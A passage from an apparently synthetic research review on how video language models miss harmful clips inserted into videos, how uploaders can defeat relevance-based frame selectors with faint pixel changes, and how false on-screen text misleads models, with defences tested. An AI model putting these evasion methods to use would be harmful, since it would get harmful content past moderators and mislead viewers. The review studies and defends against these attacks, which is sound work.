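Cao and colleagues propose three causes: sparse frame sampling, token compression, and weak use of visual evidence by the language model. Sparse sampling is the easiest to check, and it does not explain all the misses. If it did, then by the exposure rule, models that receive 16 frames of a two-minute video would notice about half of the four-second clips. The models missed 97 per cent of the replacements on average. They also missed 89 per cent of the overlays, which sampling cannot skip because they are in every frame.

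What share of the omissions skipped frames can explain depends on how many frames a model receives. The study's overview lists 8 or 16 frames for VideoLLaMA2, 16 for ShareGPT4Video, 4 to 64 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and one frame per second for LLaVA-Video, although the experiments may have used other settings. The next table applies the exposure rule to a four-second clip in a two-minute video, with an overall omission rate of 97 per cent. It assumes that a model always answers "no" when it receives no frames from the clip.

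| Frames sampled | Videos in which the sampler skips the clip | Share of omissions this explains | Omission rate in the remaining videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77% | 79% | 87% |
| 16 | 50% | 52% | 94% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Skipped frames can therefore explain about half of the omissions at 16 frames and none at 32. Even at 8 frames, the model would have to miss most of the clips the sampler picked.

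In their companion study on prompt-guided sampling, Cao and colleagues repeated the four-second replacement with 32 evenly spaced frames. In a subset of 48 videos, they counted an average of 0.92 inserted frames among the 32 sampled. A four-second clip can rarely supply two frames at that spacing, so the sampler must have picked one in roughly nine videos out of ten. The six models in that study still missed 93 to 99 per cent of the clips. The clips also carried faint pixel noise designed to mislead prompt-guided samplers, but the noise probably didn't cause the misses. In a smaller test under uniform sampling, Qwen3-VL's omission rate was 87.5 per cent with every kind of noise tested, including plain random noise.

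Sparse sampling can still lead a model to omit an inserted clip when it catches one of the clip's frames, because one frame out of 32 is little evidence. When a prompt-guided sampler gave the model three or four inserted frames instead of one, omissions fell sharply. Cao and colleagues argue that the proportion of inserted frames matters more than their number. If they are right, denser uniform sampling would help only until it no longer missed the clip, because a four-second clip is one thirtieth of a two-minute video at any frame rate.

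Some models also blend sampled frames together. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) reports that eight of the models it examined, including the Qwen-VL family, encode every two frames as a single grid of tokens, which effectively adds the two pictures together. When the frames are many seconds apart, the result resembles a double exposure. A single inserted frame would therefore reach the language model mixed with an ordinary one, much like the overlay. Encoding the frames separately doubled the number of tokens and improved accuracy on videos with widely spaced frames by 2.4 to 3.8 points in three models. The gain is modest, so blending is unlikely to be the main cause of omissions.

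### Why is a corner picture so easy to miss?

A picture one-fifth of the frame's height and width covers 4 per cent of its area. On a 1920×1080 screen it measures 384×216 pixels, which is large enough for a viewer to recognise a fight. If a model represents each frame as a 7×7 grid of tokens, the same picture covers the area of only about two of the 49 tokens.

The corner position makes this slightly worse. The picture is 1.4 grid squares wide and high, so it fills one square completely and covers parts of three others, where the inserted footage shares a token with the original video. Before pooling, on a 14×14 grid, the same picture would have covered the area of nearly eight tokens and filled four squares completely. A picture half the frame's height and width, the size at which LLaVA-Video-7B began to detect most of the clips, covers the area of about 12 of the 49 pooled tokens.

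*InCue* (2026), which tested a method for directing a model's attention within still images, found a similar limit. When the object in question was extremely small, directing attention to the right place barely helped because the visual tokens had already lost the necessary detail. This happened mainly when the whole image was limited to a small number of tokens, such as 576, and a pooled video frame may have only 49.

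Zhu and colleagues tested compression by removing it. They used corner-picture and overlay videos that each model had already missed, and cleaned the frames with one of two defences against tampering. With compression in place, the models detected 4.8 per cent of the clips. Without it, they detected 11.0 per cent. The gains varied widely:

- VideoLLaMA3 improved by 28 points on pornography and 4.8 on crime, but got 4 points worse on violence.
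- The 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model improved by 17 points on crime, 14.8 on pornography and 6.2 on violence.
- LLaVA-Video-7B improved by at most 4 points in any category.
- ShareGPT4Video, which arranges all 32 frames into one large picture, improved by at most 4.2 points when that picture could take up more tiles.

Compression therefore contributes to omission, at least in some models. But without compression, models still missed 89 per cent of the clips they had missed before. The test also doesn't measure how often models miss such clips overall, because it included only videos they had already missed.

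Zhu and colleagues suggest that pornography is easier to detect because a single frame can be enough, while violence and crime often depend on what happens over several frames. This fits the corner-picture results, in which the models missed 76 per cent of pornographic clips and 98 per cent of violent ones. But it doesn't explain why all five models missed every pornographic replacement, including any from which the sampler had picked a frame.

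### Does the language model ignore what the encoder picks up?

To test the third proposed cause, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its visual encoder, SigLIP. For each of three categories, they gave both the same 100 ordinary videos and 100 altered ones. They used the full model's answers for the first method, and for the second they classified each video directly from the encoder's vectors, without the language model. Both methods did well on ordinary videos. On altered videos, the full model did much worse than the encoder in every category.

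This is strong evidence that something goes wrong after encoding, because the encoder could not have identified the altered videos unless the sampler had picked some of the inserted footage and the encoder had preserved enough of it. However, the comparison doesn't show that the error occurs in the language model. LLaVA-Video averages neighbouring visual tokens before passing them on, which may remove some of the information. Or the language model might have received the information but tended not to answer "yes", which would not affect a method that only sorts vectors into two groups.

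Research on still images gives stronger evidence that the problem is in the language model. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple drawings, with questions such as how many times two lines cross. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors of two small open models, before and after the projector. These classifiers solved two of the tasks with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy, although the models often failed such tasks. The vectors still held the answer after projection, so the models must have had difficulty turning it into words.

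The cause is less clear. Models may leave out inserted scenes because of expectations learned from text. In *InCue*, for example, a model assumed that fire hydrants are red and tablecloths white, whatever the picture showed. A model might similarly expect a cooking video to contain no robbery, but nobody seems to have tested this with inserted scenes. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models convert things in a picture into names, reason with the names, and struggle when something has no ready name. That may explain failures with abstract shapes, but it seems less likely to explain missed fights and robberies, which have ordinary names.

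The overlay rules out skipped frames, but it is weaker evidence of this problem than it first appears. It mixes two pictures before the encoder processes them, and encoders learn mostly from ordinary images, so a failure could start in the encoder. Raising the overlay's opacity from 0.3 to 0.7 slightly improved the results of two LLaVA models and hardly changed those of the other three models.

### A "yes" can also be wrong

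When a model had correctly answered "yes", Cao and colleagues also asked it when the harmful event happened, where in the frame it was, and what it looked like. They report nine examples, three for each type of insertion, and the model gave the wrong time in all nine. In four of them, it gave a time after the end of the video.

In one video lasting less than two minutes, a theft appeared for three seconds, starting at the 51-second mark. The model placed the crime at 59 minutes and described a woman with long blonde hair in a hospital, talking to someone off camera. In another video, the inserted footage showed a scuffle, but the model described a crashed helicopter.

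The model located all three corner pictures correctly. It usually gave the centre as the event's location for clips that filled the frame. Most of its descriptions did not match the inserted footage. Some matched harmless parts of the original video, which the model had not identified as harmful before the edit.

These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur. But they show that a model can answer "yes" without recognising the inserted scene, so the reported omission rates may be too low. A moderator who went to the time the model gave would find nothing wrong and might approve the video.

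Sparse sampling also makes it hard for models to locate events in time. Zhang and Madikeri (2026), in *The Visual Bottleneck*, measured the overlap between the time span a model gave for an event and the true one. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the average overlap fell from 56.0 per cent with dense sampling to 22.3 per cent with 16 frames. They write that moderation systems on large platforms have to work with 8 to 16 frames per video because so many videos are uploaded.

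### Do newer models do better?

The companion study comes closest to a replication on current models. Cao and colleagues added terrorism, scams and suicide, bringing the categories of harm to six, and gave each model 32 uniformly sampled frames instead of using its own sampling method. Qwen3-VL-8B missed 97 per cent of the inserted clips, Molmo2-8B 96 per cent and InternVL3.5-8B 93 per cent. These rates are as high as those for the older models, but at its usual two frames per second, Qwen3-VL would have received about eight frames of each clip.

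The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a test with very different results. Qwen's developers inserted one conspicuous frame into a long video, sampled the video at one frame per second, and asked the largest Qwen3-VL model a question that depended on that frame. The model answered every question correctly for videos of up to 30 minutes, in which the inserted frame was one of about 1,800, and 99.5 per cent correctly for videos of about two hours.

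This result is evidence against the idea that a low proportion of inserted frames is enough to cause an omission. The developers' model may have done better because it has 235 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and because their questions were about the inserted frame itself. A model can answer "no" to "does this video contain violence?" without finding anything. The developers were also testing their own product, but a current model can evidently find a single frame in a long video and use it in an answer.

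*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) ran a similar test with a control that the omission study lacks. It replaced one frame of a long video with an unrelated picture and asked a multiple-choice question about the picture. It counted only questions that the model could answer when given the picture alone. InternVL3.5-2B sampled 144 frames from every video, so it missed the picture more often in longer videos. Its accuracy fell by about 17 points as the videos grew from 144 to 2,025 frames. At 2,025 frames, it sampled only about one frame in 14, so its accuracy should have fallen far more if it relied on the picture. InternVL3.5-2B may often have failed to use the picture even when it had sampled it, or guessed well from the four options.

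Denser sampling clearly helps when the sampler would otherwise skip the scene. It may also help when the sampler already catches the scene, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions about very brief events correctly at five frames per second than at one. Repeating the four-second replacement on one current model at several frame rates and resolutions would test this more directly, but nobody seems to have done so. Both follow-up studies share authors with the original, so an independent replication would be useful.

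Proprietary systems are another gap. Cao and colleagues say they left them out of the companion study because outsiders can't inspect or replace the systems' samplers. That prevents an attack study on prompt-guided sampling, but the original experiment could still be run on these systems because it needs only an uploaded video and a question. A harmless, conspicuous insert would be enough, such as a few seconds of a football match in a cooking video.

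*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested proprietary models, but on a different kind of harm. Every scene in its videos is harmless by itself, but the combination is offensive or dangerous. People judged 96 per cent of a sample of these videos harmful, while GPT-5.4 detected 11.2 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.7 per cent. The models appear to miss this harm because they reason poorly across scenes, so the result may not carry over to a plainly visible robbery.

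The same experiment shows how much the question matters. When the researchers gave the models a list of harm categories, Gemini's detection rate rose to 44.3 per cent and Claude's to 38.3 per cent, but GPT-5.4's rose only to 14.5 per cent. The original omission study used a single form of question that named the harm, a hint that someone asking for a summary doesn't give. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that models given one task left out other things they could report when asked. Omission may therefore be even more common in summaries, the use that most worried Cao and colleagues.

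### Suggested remedies

Cao and colleagues suggest three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to choose frames by their relevance to the user's question. The second is to pick some frames at random and have a model check each one as a separate image, which avoids most of the token compression. The third is to give visual evidence more weight when the language model writes its answer.

Checking frames separately looks promising. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, 4.1-mini, searched for faulty frames among thousands of normal ones from video game footage and succeeded 10 per cent of the time. When a model judged selected frames one by one, accuracy was 74 per cent. The second task was easier, because the model did not have to work out when the fault occurred and many of the faults were error messages on the screen. Still,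 the gap is large enough to make the method worth trying on inserted scenes.

However, random selection is an inefficient way to find a short scene. In a two-minute video, each random frame has a 1 in 30 chance of landing in a four-second clip. Sixteen random frames would all miss it 58 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of catching it takes 89 frames. Thirty-one evenly spaced frames are certain to catch it. Picking one frame at random from each two-second interval is also certain to catch it and is harder for an editor to predict, but it takes 60 frames.

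The results in *InCue* suggest that giving visual evidence more weight would fix only some errors. Stronger attention to the right part of an image made the correct answer more likely, but when the model started out confident in a wrong answer, the increase was often too small to change that answer.

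## Does choosing frames by relevance to the question reduce the risk?

In their companion study, Cao and colleagues tested whether models miss fewer inserted scenes when the software chooses frames by their relevance to the user's question. In the study's 2026 revision, choosing frames this way helps a great deal when the question names the inserted event. With the best of three selectors, models missed 16.7 per cent of four-second replacements, compared with more than 90 per cent under uniform sampling. The benefit is much less certain when the question is general, and an uploader can remove most of the benefit by altering the pixels of the inserted clip.

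### From candidates to chosen frames

Suppose an editor replaces four seconds of the two-minute cooking video with a robbery, and a moderator asks a model whether the video shows a crime. Prompt-guided sampling has three steps:

1. The software extracts a dense pool of candidate frames, for example one per second. The cooking video supplies about 120 candidates, including four from the robbery.
2. A scoring model gives each candidate a relevance score for the question.
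3. The software keeps the N candidates with the highest scores, puts them back in time order and passes them to the video language model. N is often 32.

The scoring model is usually small, because it has to process every candidate frame. CLIP and BLIP are common choices. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors, and the score is the similarity between the frame's vector and the question's. BLIP estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a text matches a picture.

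Thirty-two evenly spaced frames would include one frame of the robbery, or occasionally two. If all four candidate frames of the robbery rank in the top 32 for relevance, the robbery's share of the frames the model receives rises from about 3 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

*FRAG* (Huang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) selects frames by relevance alone. It takes 256 evenly spaced candidates and asks a full multimodal model, separately for each one, whether the image contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of a "yes" is the frame's score. On two benchmarks with videos averaging 8 and 12 minutes, this raised the accuracy of five models by 1.6 to 5.8 points over evenly spaced frames. It made little difference for clips of under a minute, which evenly spaced frames already cover well. When the pool grew to 1,024 candidates, accuracy fell because the highest-scoring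 frames bunched together in one short stretch of the video.

*Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AKS, which combines relevance with coverage of the timeline. AKS compares the average relevance score of the top N candidate frames with the average for all candidates. A large gap suggests that the evidence is concentrated in a few places, so AKS keeps the top N. If the gap is small, AKS splits the video in half, allots N/2 frames to each half, and repeats the test there.

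Tang and colleagues also tested choosing frames by relevance alone, without considering coverage. On a benchmark whose questions mostly concern a single moment, this method scored 62.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 for uniform sampling. On Video-MME, whose questions often need evidence from several moments, it scored 63.7, slightly below the 64.4 for uniform sampling. AKS scored highest on both, with 62.7 and 65.3.

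DKS works down the relevance ranking but skips any frame that is too similar to one it has already kept. It does this because Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Video-Language Models to 10K Frames via Hierarchical Differential Distillation*, found that about 90 per cent of the attention models gave to a video when processing a question went to less than 5 per cent of its frames, and that those frames looked much alike.

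### How much does it help against an inserted scene?

Cao and colleagues used each selector to choose frames for the same six models and repeated the four-second replacement. The table gives the average omission rates, which they report as attack success rates. The last column is for clips with altered pixels.

| Sampling method | Rule | Omission, plain clip | Omission, altered clip |
|---|---|---|---|
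| Uniform | even spacing | roughly 90% | 96.5% |
| DKS | relevance, minus similar frames | 42% | 90.5% |
| AKS | relevance plus coverage | 30% | 88.8% |
| FRAG | relevance alone | 16.7% | 90.5% |

The figure of roughly 90 per cent comes from the original replacement experiment by Cao and colleagues. Only three of the five models in the original experiment were also tested in this one, and the original covered fewer categories of harm. The size of the improvement is therefore approximate, but those differences are far too small to explain it.

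The order of the selectors fits how they choose frames. Frames from one robbery look alike, so DKS tends to keep only one or two. AKS takes some of its 32 frames from the rest of the video. FRAG does neither, so it can select all the robbery frames.

In this experiment, AKS and FRAG kept an average of 3.5 to 3.8 of the four inserted frames. The improvement seems to come from giving the model several inserted frames. Models usually missed the scene when uniform sampling gave them about one, so a selector that guaranteed only one would help little.

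The number of frames kept doesn't fully explain the misses, though. AKS and FRAG kept almost the same number on average, but models missed nearly twice as many clips with AKS. Perhaps AKS kept all four frames in most videos and none in a few, or the other 28 frames affect the answer. Even with FRAG, the miss rate ranged from 4 per cent for Molmo2 on crime clips to 36 per cent for ShareGPT4Video on pornographic clips.

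### What if the question doesn't mention the event?

These results come from conditions very favourable to the selectors. Cao and colleagues had each selector score the frames against a caption of the inserted clip, written by a video language model, so the selector already had a description of what it was supposed to find. A real moderator doesn't have that description, although a question such as "does this video contain violence?" at least names the category of content.

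A question about which ingredients the cook used contains no hint of the robbery. FRAG would rank close-ups of the food highest and could fill all 32 places without keeping any frame of the robbery, while uniform sampling would have kept one. Choosing frames by relevance might therefore make omission more likely for questions like this. The study doesn't report how often models miss an unaltered clip when the selector gets an unrelated question, so the size of this risk is unknown.

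Research on ordinary accuracy supports the same conclusion. *KFS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for frame selectors, found that methods based on similarity to the question often do worse than uniform sampling when the question has little to do with specific content in the video. It proposes measuring how closely the question and video match, and relying less on relevance when the match is poor. *AdaRD-key* (2025) adds a similar check to its selector.

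The extra rules in AKS and DKS could help here, even though they make both selectors worse at finding a named event. If no part of the cooking video stands out for the question, AKS spreads its frames across the timeline. DKS skips near-identical shots of the pan, which leaves room for frames that look different. Nobody seems to have tested either selector on inserted scenes with an unrelated question.

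A moderator can avoid the problem by asking about each kind of harm separately, but the software then has to select frames again for each question. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for answering questions about videos, does this and can pass on different frames of the same video each time. With CLIP, the software can compute each frame's vector once and reuse it, but FRAG has to run a full multimodal model on every candidate frame for each question. For six categories of harm and 256 candidates, that means 1,536 calls per video.

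### Can an uploader lower the relevance score?

A relevance score depends on the pixels, which the uploader controls, whereas a fixed schedule depends only on time. Cao and colleagues made faint changes to the inserted clips that lowered the clips' scores from 0.81–0.99 to below 0.001. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on omission. They assumed the uploader cannot query the moderator's system and does not know its question, selector or scoring model.

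With these changes, the average omission rate returned to 84–97 per cent across all 18 pairs of selector and model. The lowest rate for any category was 72 per cent. Longer clips were harder to hide, especially from AKS and FRAG, but with DKS the models still missed 68 per cent of clips lasting 36 seconds.

The researchers asked the three models that could hold a conversation to look for harm, describe it, and then check again with some guidance. Omission was still usually about as high as with a single question. Some models labeled the video harmful but named the wrong event, such as a theft instead of a shooting.

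The researchers themselves judged that the scenes were still recognisable, but they did not test whether other viewers notice the changes. Standard measures of image quality showed some distortion, so a human reviewer might notice that the picture looks wrong, but many uploads are never reviewed by a person.

### Does the fault lie in selection?

Cao and colleagues argue that frame samplers drop the altered frames before the video language model processes anything. Another possibility is that the model receives the frames but can't recognise the scene because of the changes. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers varied only the pixel changes, keeping the video and insertion point the same, and counted how many of the four inserted frames each sampler kept.

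Across 48 videos, AKS kept an average of 1.69 frames of the plain clip and 0.71 of the altered one. Uniform sampling kept 0.92 in both cases because it ignores what is in a frame, so its result is a baseline and doesn't show that the frames were undamaged. SKE, which removes near-duplicate frames but ignores the question, is a more informative comparison. It kept 1.52 plain frames and 1.44 altered ones, so the changes hardly affected a sampler that uses the picture in another way.

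AKS kept fewer altered frames than uniform sampling, so the changes more than cancelled its advantage. The same happened when the researchers varied the number of frames AKS kept from a pool of about 136. They used different sets of videos, so the figures for 32 frames differ slightly from those above. The second column is four frames multiplied by the share of the pool that the sampler keeps.

| Frames kept | Inserted frames expected with even spacing | AKS, plain clip | AKS, altered clip |
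|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 1.9 | 2.86 | 1.31 |
| 128 | 3.8 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The zero for a plain clip at 16 frames is odd, because the selector had a description of the clip and still did worse than even spacing would have. The study doesn't explain this.

It is also unclear why AKS kept only 1.69 plain frames here when it kept at least 3.5 in the main experiment. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to larger pools, since 32 frames are a smaller share of 136 candidates than of the 60 to 130 in the main experiment. But 130 is almost the same as 136, so pool size can explain only part of the difference. The coverage rule may also have been stricter in these tests, which used the researchers' own smaller-scale versions of the selectors. If AKS divided 136 candidates into 32 equal bins and took the best frame from each, a clip of four candidates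 would span 1.7 bins on average, almost exactly the measured 1.69.

The evidence that selection removes the altered frames is therefore good for AKS but weak for DKS. DKS dropped only 13 per cent of the inserted frames it would otherwise have kept when the changes were aimed at its own scoring model, and none when they were aimed at a different one, as in the main experiment. Yet omission with DKS rose from 42 to 90.5 per cent. Unless the smaller-scale version of DKS behaves differently from the one in the main experiment, most of that rise must come from something that happens after selection.

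The changes may therefore also make the scene harder for the video language model to recognise. As evidence against this, the researchers report that the kind of pixel change made no difference to Qwen3-VL's omission rate under uniform sampling, but that rate was already 87.5 per cent and could not have risen much. A better test would be to give the model all four frames, both plain and altered, without a selector. For FRAG, the researchers say they can't tell from their measurements how much of the omission is due to selection.

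A more robust selector would solve the problem if the frames disappear only during selection, but it would not help a model that can't recognise the frames it receives.

### Re-encoding and other defences

Platforms usually re-encode uploaded videos, and the moderator's system processes the re-encoded version. H.264 and H.265 are common compression formats. In tests with AKS, Cao and colleagues measured how well the pixel changes survived re-encoding.

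| Processing after upload | Inserted frames kept, out of 4 | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 94% |
| H.264, moderate compression | 1.22 | 83% |
| H.265, same setting | 1.28 | 82% |
| H.264, heavier compression | 1.52 | 77% |
| Reduction to 360p | 1.85 | 46% |

Reducing the resolution to 360p, or 360 lines of pixels, works best because averaging neighbouring pixels blurs out much of the alteration. Between the last two rows, the number of frames kept rises only from 1.52 to 1.85, while omission falls by 31 points. This again suggests that the changes affect more than selection, although a small increase in frames might change some answers.

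The table has no figures for plain clips that went through the same processing, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 46 per cent is due to the pixel changes. The researchers also did not test changes designed to survive re-encoding, which might work better.

A moderator could avoid some of the loss of detail by scoring the frames in a 360p copy and then giving the model the full-resolution versions of the chosen frames. Nobody seems to have tried this. It might protect the selection, but it would not undo any effect of the changes on the model itself.

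The researchers also tested seven defences on LLaVA-Video with DKS. Combining the relevance scores of several models worked best, lowering omission by 15.7 points, from 93.2 to 77.5 per cent, because changes aimed at one scoring model can leave another's score almost untouched. The same model and selector missed about 55 per cent of clips without the pixel changes, so the defence reversed roughly two-fifths of the increase those changes caused. Adding a separate harm detector for the sampled frames lowered omission by 8 points, and the other five defences lowered it by 2 to 9. An uploader who knew about the extra models could target them too, so these defences might do worse in practice.

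Cao and colleagues make four recommendations for people who run such systems, and warn that none of them is enough alone:

- Vary the number of frames kept at random, so that an uploader can't tell how far a score has to fall. This looks like the weakest of the four, because their own attack succeeded without knowing the number.
- Run the harm filter on a different underlying model from the one that scores relevance. The result for combined scores supports this indirectly.
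- Check a random sample of the discarded frames. In the cooking video, a selector that keeps 32 of 120 candidates discards 88. If all four robbery frames are among them, a random check of 10 has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one, and a check of 20 has a 65 per cent chance. Checking every fourth candidate in the pool would always include one, at a cost of 30 frames.
- Log the relevance scores, so that staff can find a sudden collapse afterwards. This works only if ordinary frames score noticeably higher than altered ones. When the question is about violence, most of a cooking video may score close to zero anyway.

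Checking discarded frames seems most useful because it doesn't depend on the relevance score. The check still has to recognise the scene, so it would probably work better if it processed each frame as a separate image.

### Models that don't need to select

The finding applies only where software selects some candidate frames and discards the rest. At Qwen3-VL's usual two frames per second, the cooking video supplies about 240 frames, all within the model's limit, so there is no ranking to manipulate. In their tests, Cao and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL's sampler with each of the three selectors, so the model's omission rates of 91 to 96 per cent with altered clips do not describe it as released. The table of frame counts shows the same effect when few frames are discarded. AKS kept 128 of about 136 candidates, including an average of 3.25 of the four altered frames.

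Dense sampling avoids this weakness, but the model's answer may still omit the scene, and a long enough video will exceed even a large limit.

The study left out proprietary systems partly because their published descriptions mention only uniform sampling. Gemini's now include an agentic mode, in which the model chooses what to load. This mode may not rank frames as these selectors do, so the results may not carry over, but it raises the same concern about scenes that the question doesn't mention.

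Some designs reduce the detail of low-ranking frames instead of discarding them. Cheng and colleagues developed DKS for a model that passes each unselected frame to the language model as a single token. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) combines a dense, low-resolution version of the whole video with a few selected frames at high resolution. This improved average accuracy by 10.6 per cent over using the original resolution throughout, with the same number of visual tokens. In such designs, a low relevance score would reduce the robbery's detail but not remove it. One token is probably too little to identify a robbery, though a low-resolution frame might be enough. Neither design appears to have been tested on an inserted scene with altered pixels.

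## What does a model answer when on-screen text or speech contradicts the picture?

A false caption that stays on screen for the whole video appears in every frame the sampler picks, so the model always receives it. Open models usually answer according to the caption, even when the picture plainly shows something else. Google's Gemini models are much less likely to accept a false description of a scene, but they often accept a false statement presented as the answer to the user's question.

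### Labels on still images

Researchers call text that contradicts the picture a typographic attack, and first studied it in still images. In 2021, Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects and found that CLIP, the model that some frame selectors use to score relevance, classified each object as the thing named on its label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes this work and cites a later benchmark, SCAM, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 per cent.

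CLIP only matches pictures with text, but some models that write answers use its image encoder. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) predicted that such models, including LLaVA, would inherit CLIP's weakness to misleading text in images.

Added text can also mislead newer models. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and several other models could tell real images from fake ones with text added near the top. A false label misled the models more often than random text did. So did an instruction with the same number of characters as the random text, which suggests that the meaning of the text affected the answers, as well as any part of the picture it covered.

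### One question, three captions

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a video version of this test. Its benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples from the public collections LLaVA-Video, Video-MME and TemporalBench. Each sample pairs a video with a multiple-choice question about time, actions, objects or space. The video has no added text, text that agrees with the picture, or text that contradicts it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the contradicting text, and the researchers drew it on every frame, away from the part of the picture needed for the answer.

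One of their example questions is about the colour of the sauce on a piece of meat. The sauce is reddish-brown, and one of the wrong options is yellow.

- Without added text, the model has to find the sauce in the frames and judge its colour.
- With agreeing text, a caption states that the sauce is reddish-brown. A correct answer no longer shows that the model used the picture, because it could have copied the caption.
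- With contradicting text, a caption states that the sauce is yellow. If the model now answers "yellow" but answered correctly without the caption, the caption almost certainly changed its answer.

Qi and colleagues also graded each contradiction from 1 to 5. At level 1, the text mentions a side detail and doesn't rule out the right answer. At level 2, it attaches an action or state to the wrong person or object, and at level 3 it gives the right object a wrong property, as with the yellow sauce. At level 4, the text and the picture cannot both be true, as when a cup is on the table in one and on the floor in the other. At level 5, the text states the exact opposite of the picture, such as left instead of right.

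The main measure is the resistance rate:

resistance rate = correct answers with contradicting text / all samples with contradicting text

The resistance rate is the model's accuracy when the text is false, so it depends on both how well the model understands the video and how easily text misleads it. A model with a resistance rate of 40 per cent might score 45 per cent without text, in which case the text did little harm, or 90 per cent, in which case it did a great deal. Qi and colleagues report the loss of accuracy separately, and adding it to the resistance rate gives the accuracy without text.

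### How much accuracy do models lose?

In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy without text, and the second is the resistance rate. All figures are percentages.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | Video-MME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 → 72.8 | 60.8 → 60.1 | 77.1 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.8 → 50.2 | 55.3 → 42.6 | 63.3 → 26.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 102.1 → 49.7 | 52.9 → 38.4 | 64.3 → 25.9 |
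| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.8 → 27.6 | 48.5 → 34.7 | 59.3 → 15.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 → 27.8 | 47.7 → 28.4 | 61.9 → 12.1 |

When given false text, Qwen3-VL-8B scores below random guessing on TemporalBench. The model usually follows the text rather than making random errors. It gave the same answer as the text in 71 per cent of the LLaVA-Video samples and 88 per cent of the TemporalBench samples.

The resistance rate can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was about the same on Video-MME (60.1 per cent) and TemporalBench (61.9 per cent). But false text lowered its score by less than one point on Video-MME, where the questions were already hard for it, and by 15 points on TemporalBench.

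The open models' errors matched the text more often when it strongly contradicted the video than when it did so weakly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of errors that matched the text was 16 per cent higher with strong contradictions on LLaVA-Video and 21 per cent higher on Video-MME. For Gemini, it was 32 and 11 per cent lower, respectively. Part of the open models' increase may come from the scale used to grade contradictions, because text at level 1, the weakest, hardly points to a wrong answer.

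Questions about time were the hardest for every model on LLaVA-Video. Qi and colleagues suggest that these questions require evidence from many frames, so it is easier to answer from a caption. They also conclude that models are misled least by false text about actions, but every open model scored higher on objects than on actions in their own results for LLaVA-Video and TemporalBench.

### Which figures are unreliable?

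The table contains an accuracy of 102.1 per cent, which is impossible, and it isn't the only problem in the paper.

- On LLaVA-Video, the resistance rates of the two largest open models are probably too high. Adding each model's resistance rate to the share of answers that matched the false text gives 110 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B and 112 per cent for InternVL3.5-241B, although no answer can be both correct and the text's wrong one. The paper also reports each model's loss as a proportion of its original accuracy, and those figures imply resistance rates of about 33 and 30 per cent instead of 50.
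- The Video-MME results for Qwen3-VL-8B with both fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting repeat eight values from LLaVA-Video, including a resistance rate of 55.9 per cent. This looks like a copying error, so the real result is unknown.
- The appendix gives different accuracies from the main table. On Video-MME, it has Qwen3-VL-8B falling from 42.7 to 7.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74.1 to 58.8.
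- The paper gives the number of metrics as both 7 and 14, and the number of question attributes as both 88 and 20. It also prints values above 3 for what it defines as correlations, which cannot exceed 1.

The appendix figures matter most because they put Gemini's loss on Video-MME at 15 points, compared with under one point in the main table. The two sets of figures may come from different samples. Each sample belongs to only one condition, and Qi and colleagues found only 389 groups that contained all three versions, so some of the differences in the main table may come from comparing different videos. Both sets give strong evidence that false text misleads open models, but the exact losses are uncertain.

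### Do size, step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning help?

Larger models lose somewhat less. Between the 8-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the loss fell from 19.3 to 12.7 points on Video-MME and from 49.8 to 36.6 on TemporalBench. The biggest apparent gain was on LLaVA-Video, from 27.8 to 50.2 per cent, but 50.2 is one of the doubtful figures. If the true rate is about 33 per cent, size made little difference there.

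Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its resistance rate by less than two points on every part of the benchmark. Reasoning may not help much if it starts from the premise that the caption is correct. Fine-tuning alone added between one and four points.

The combination worked much better, raising the rate from 27.8 to 55.9 per cent on LLaVA-Video and from 12.1 to 23.7 per cent on TemporalBench. Perhaps the model needed both training examples and a chance to compare the text with the picture. It still gave the text's answer in 76 per cent of the TemporalBench samples.

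### What does the benchmark leave untested?

VisualTextTrap makes the false text unusually powerful. The text usually supports one of the answer options, so whoever wrote it knew the question. An uploader normally doesn't know what a model will be asked, although some questions are easy to predict, such as whether a video is harmful.

The benchmark's text also appears in every frame. A four-second caption in a two-minute video would usually appear in only one of 32 evenly spaced frames, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much that would matter. Models usually missed inserted scenes that brief, but one frame may be enough for them to pick up a short caption, since it can contain the whole claim.

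### When the false statement is spoken

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, compared false speech with false on-screen text. They tested eight models that process sound and pictures, using three main datasets:

- MMA-Bench asks what is visible or audible in a clip, and the answer is one of 49 labels.
- Music-AVQA asks about musical performances.
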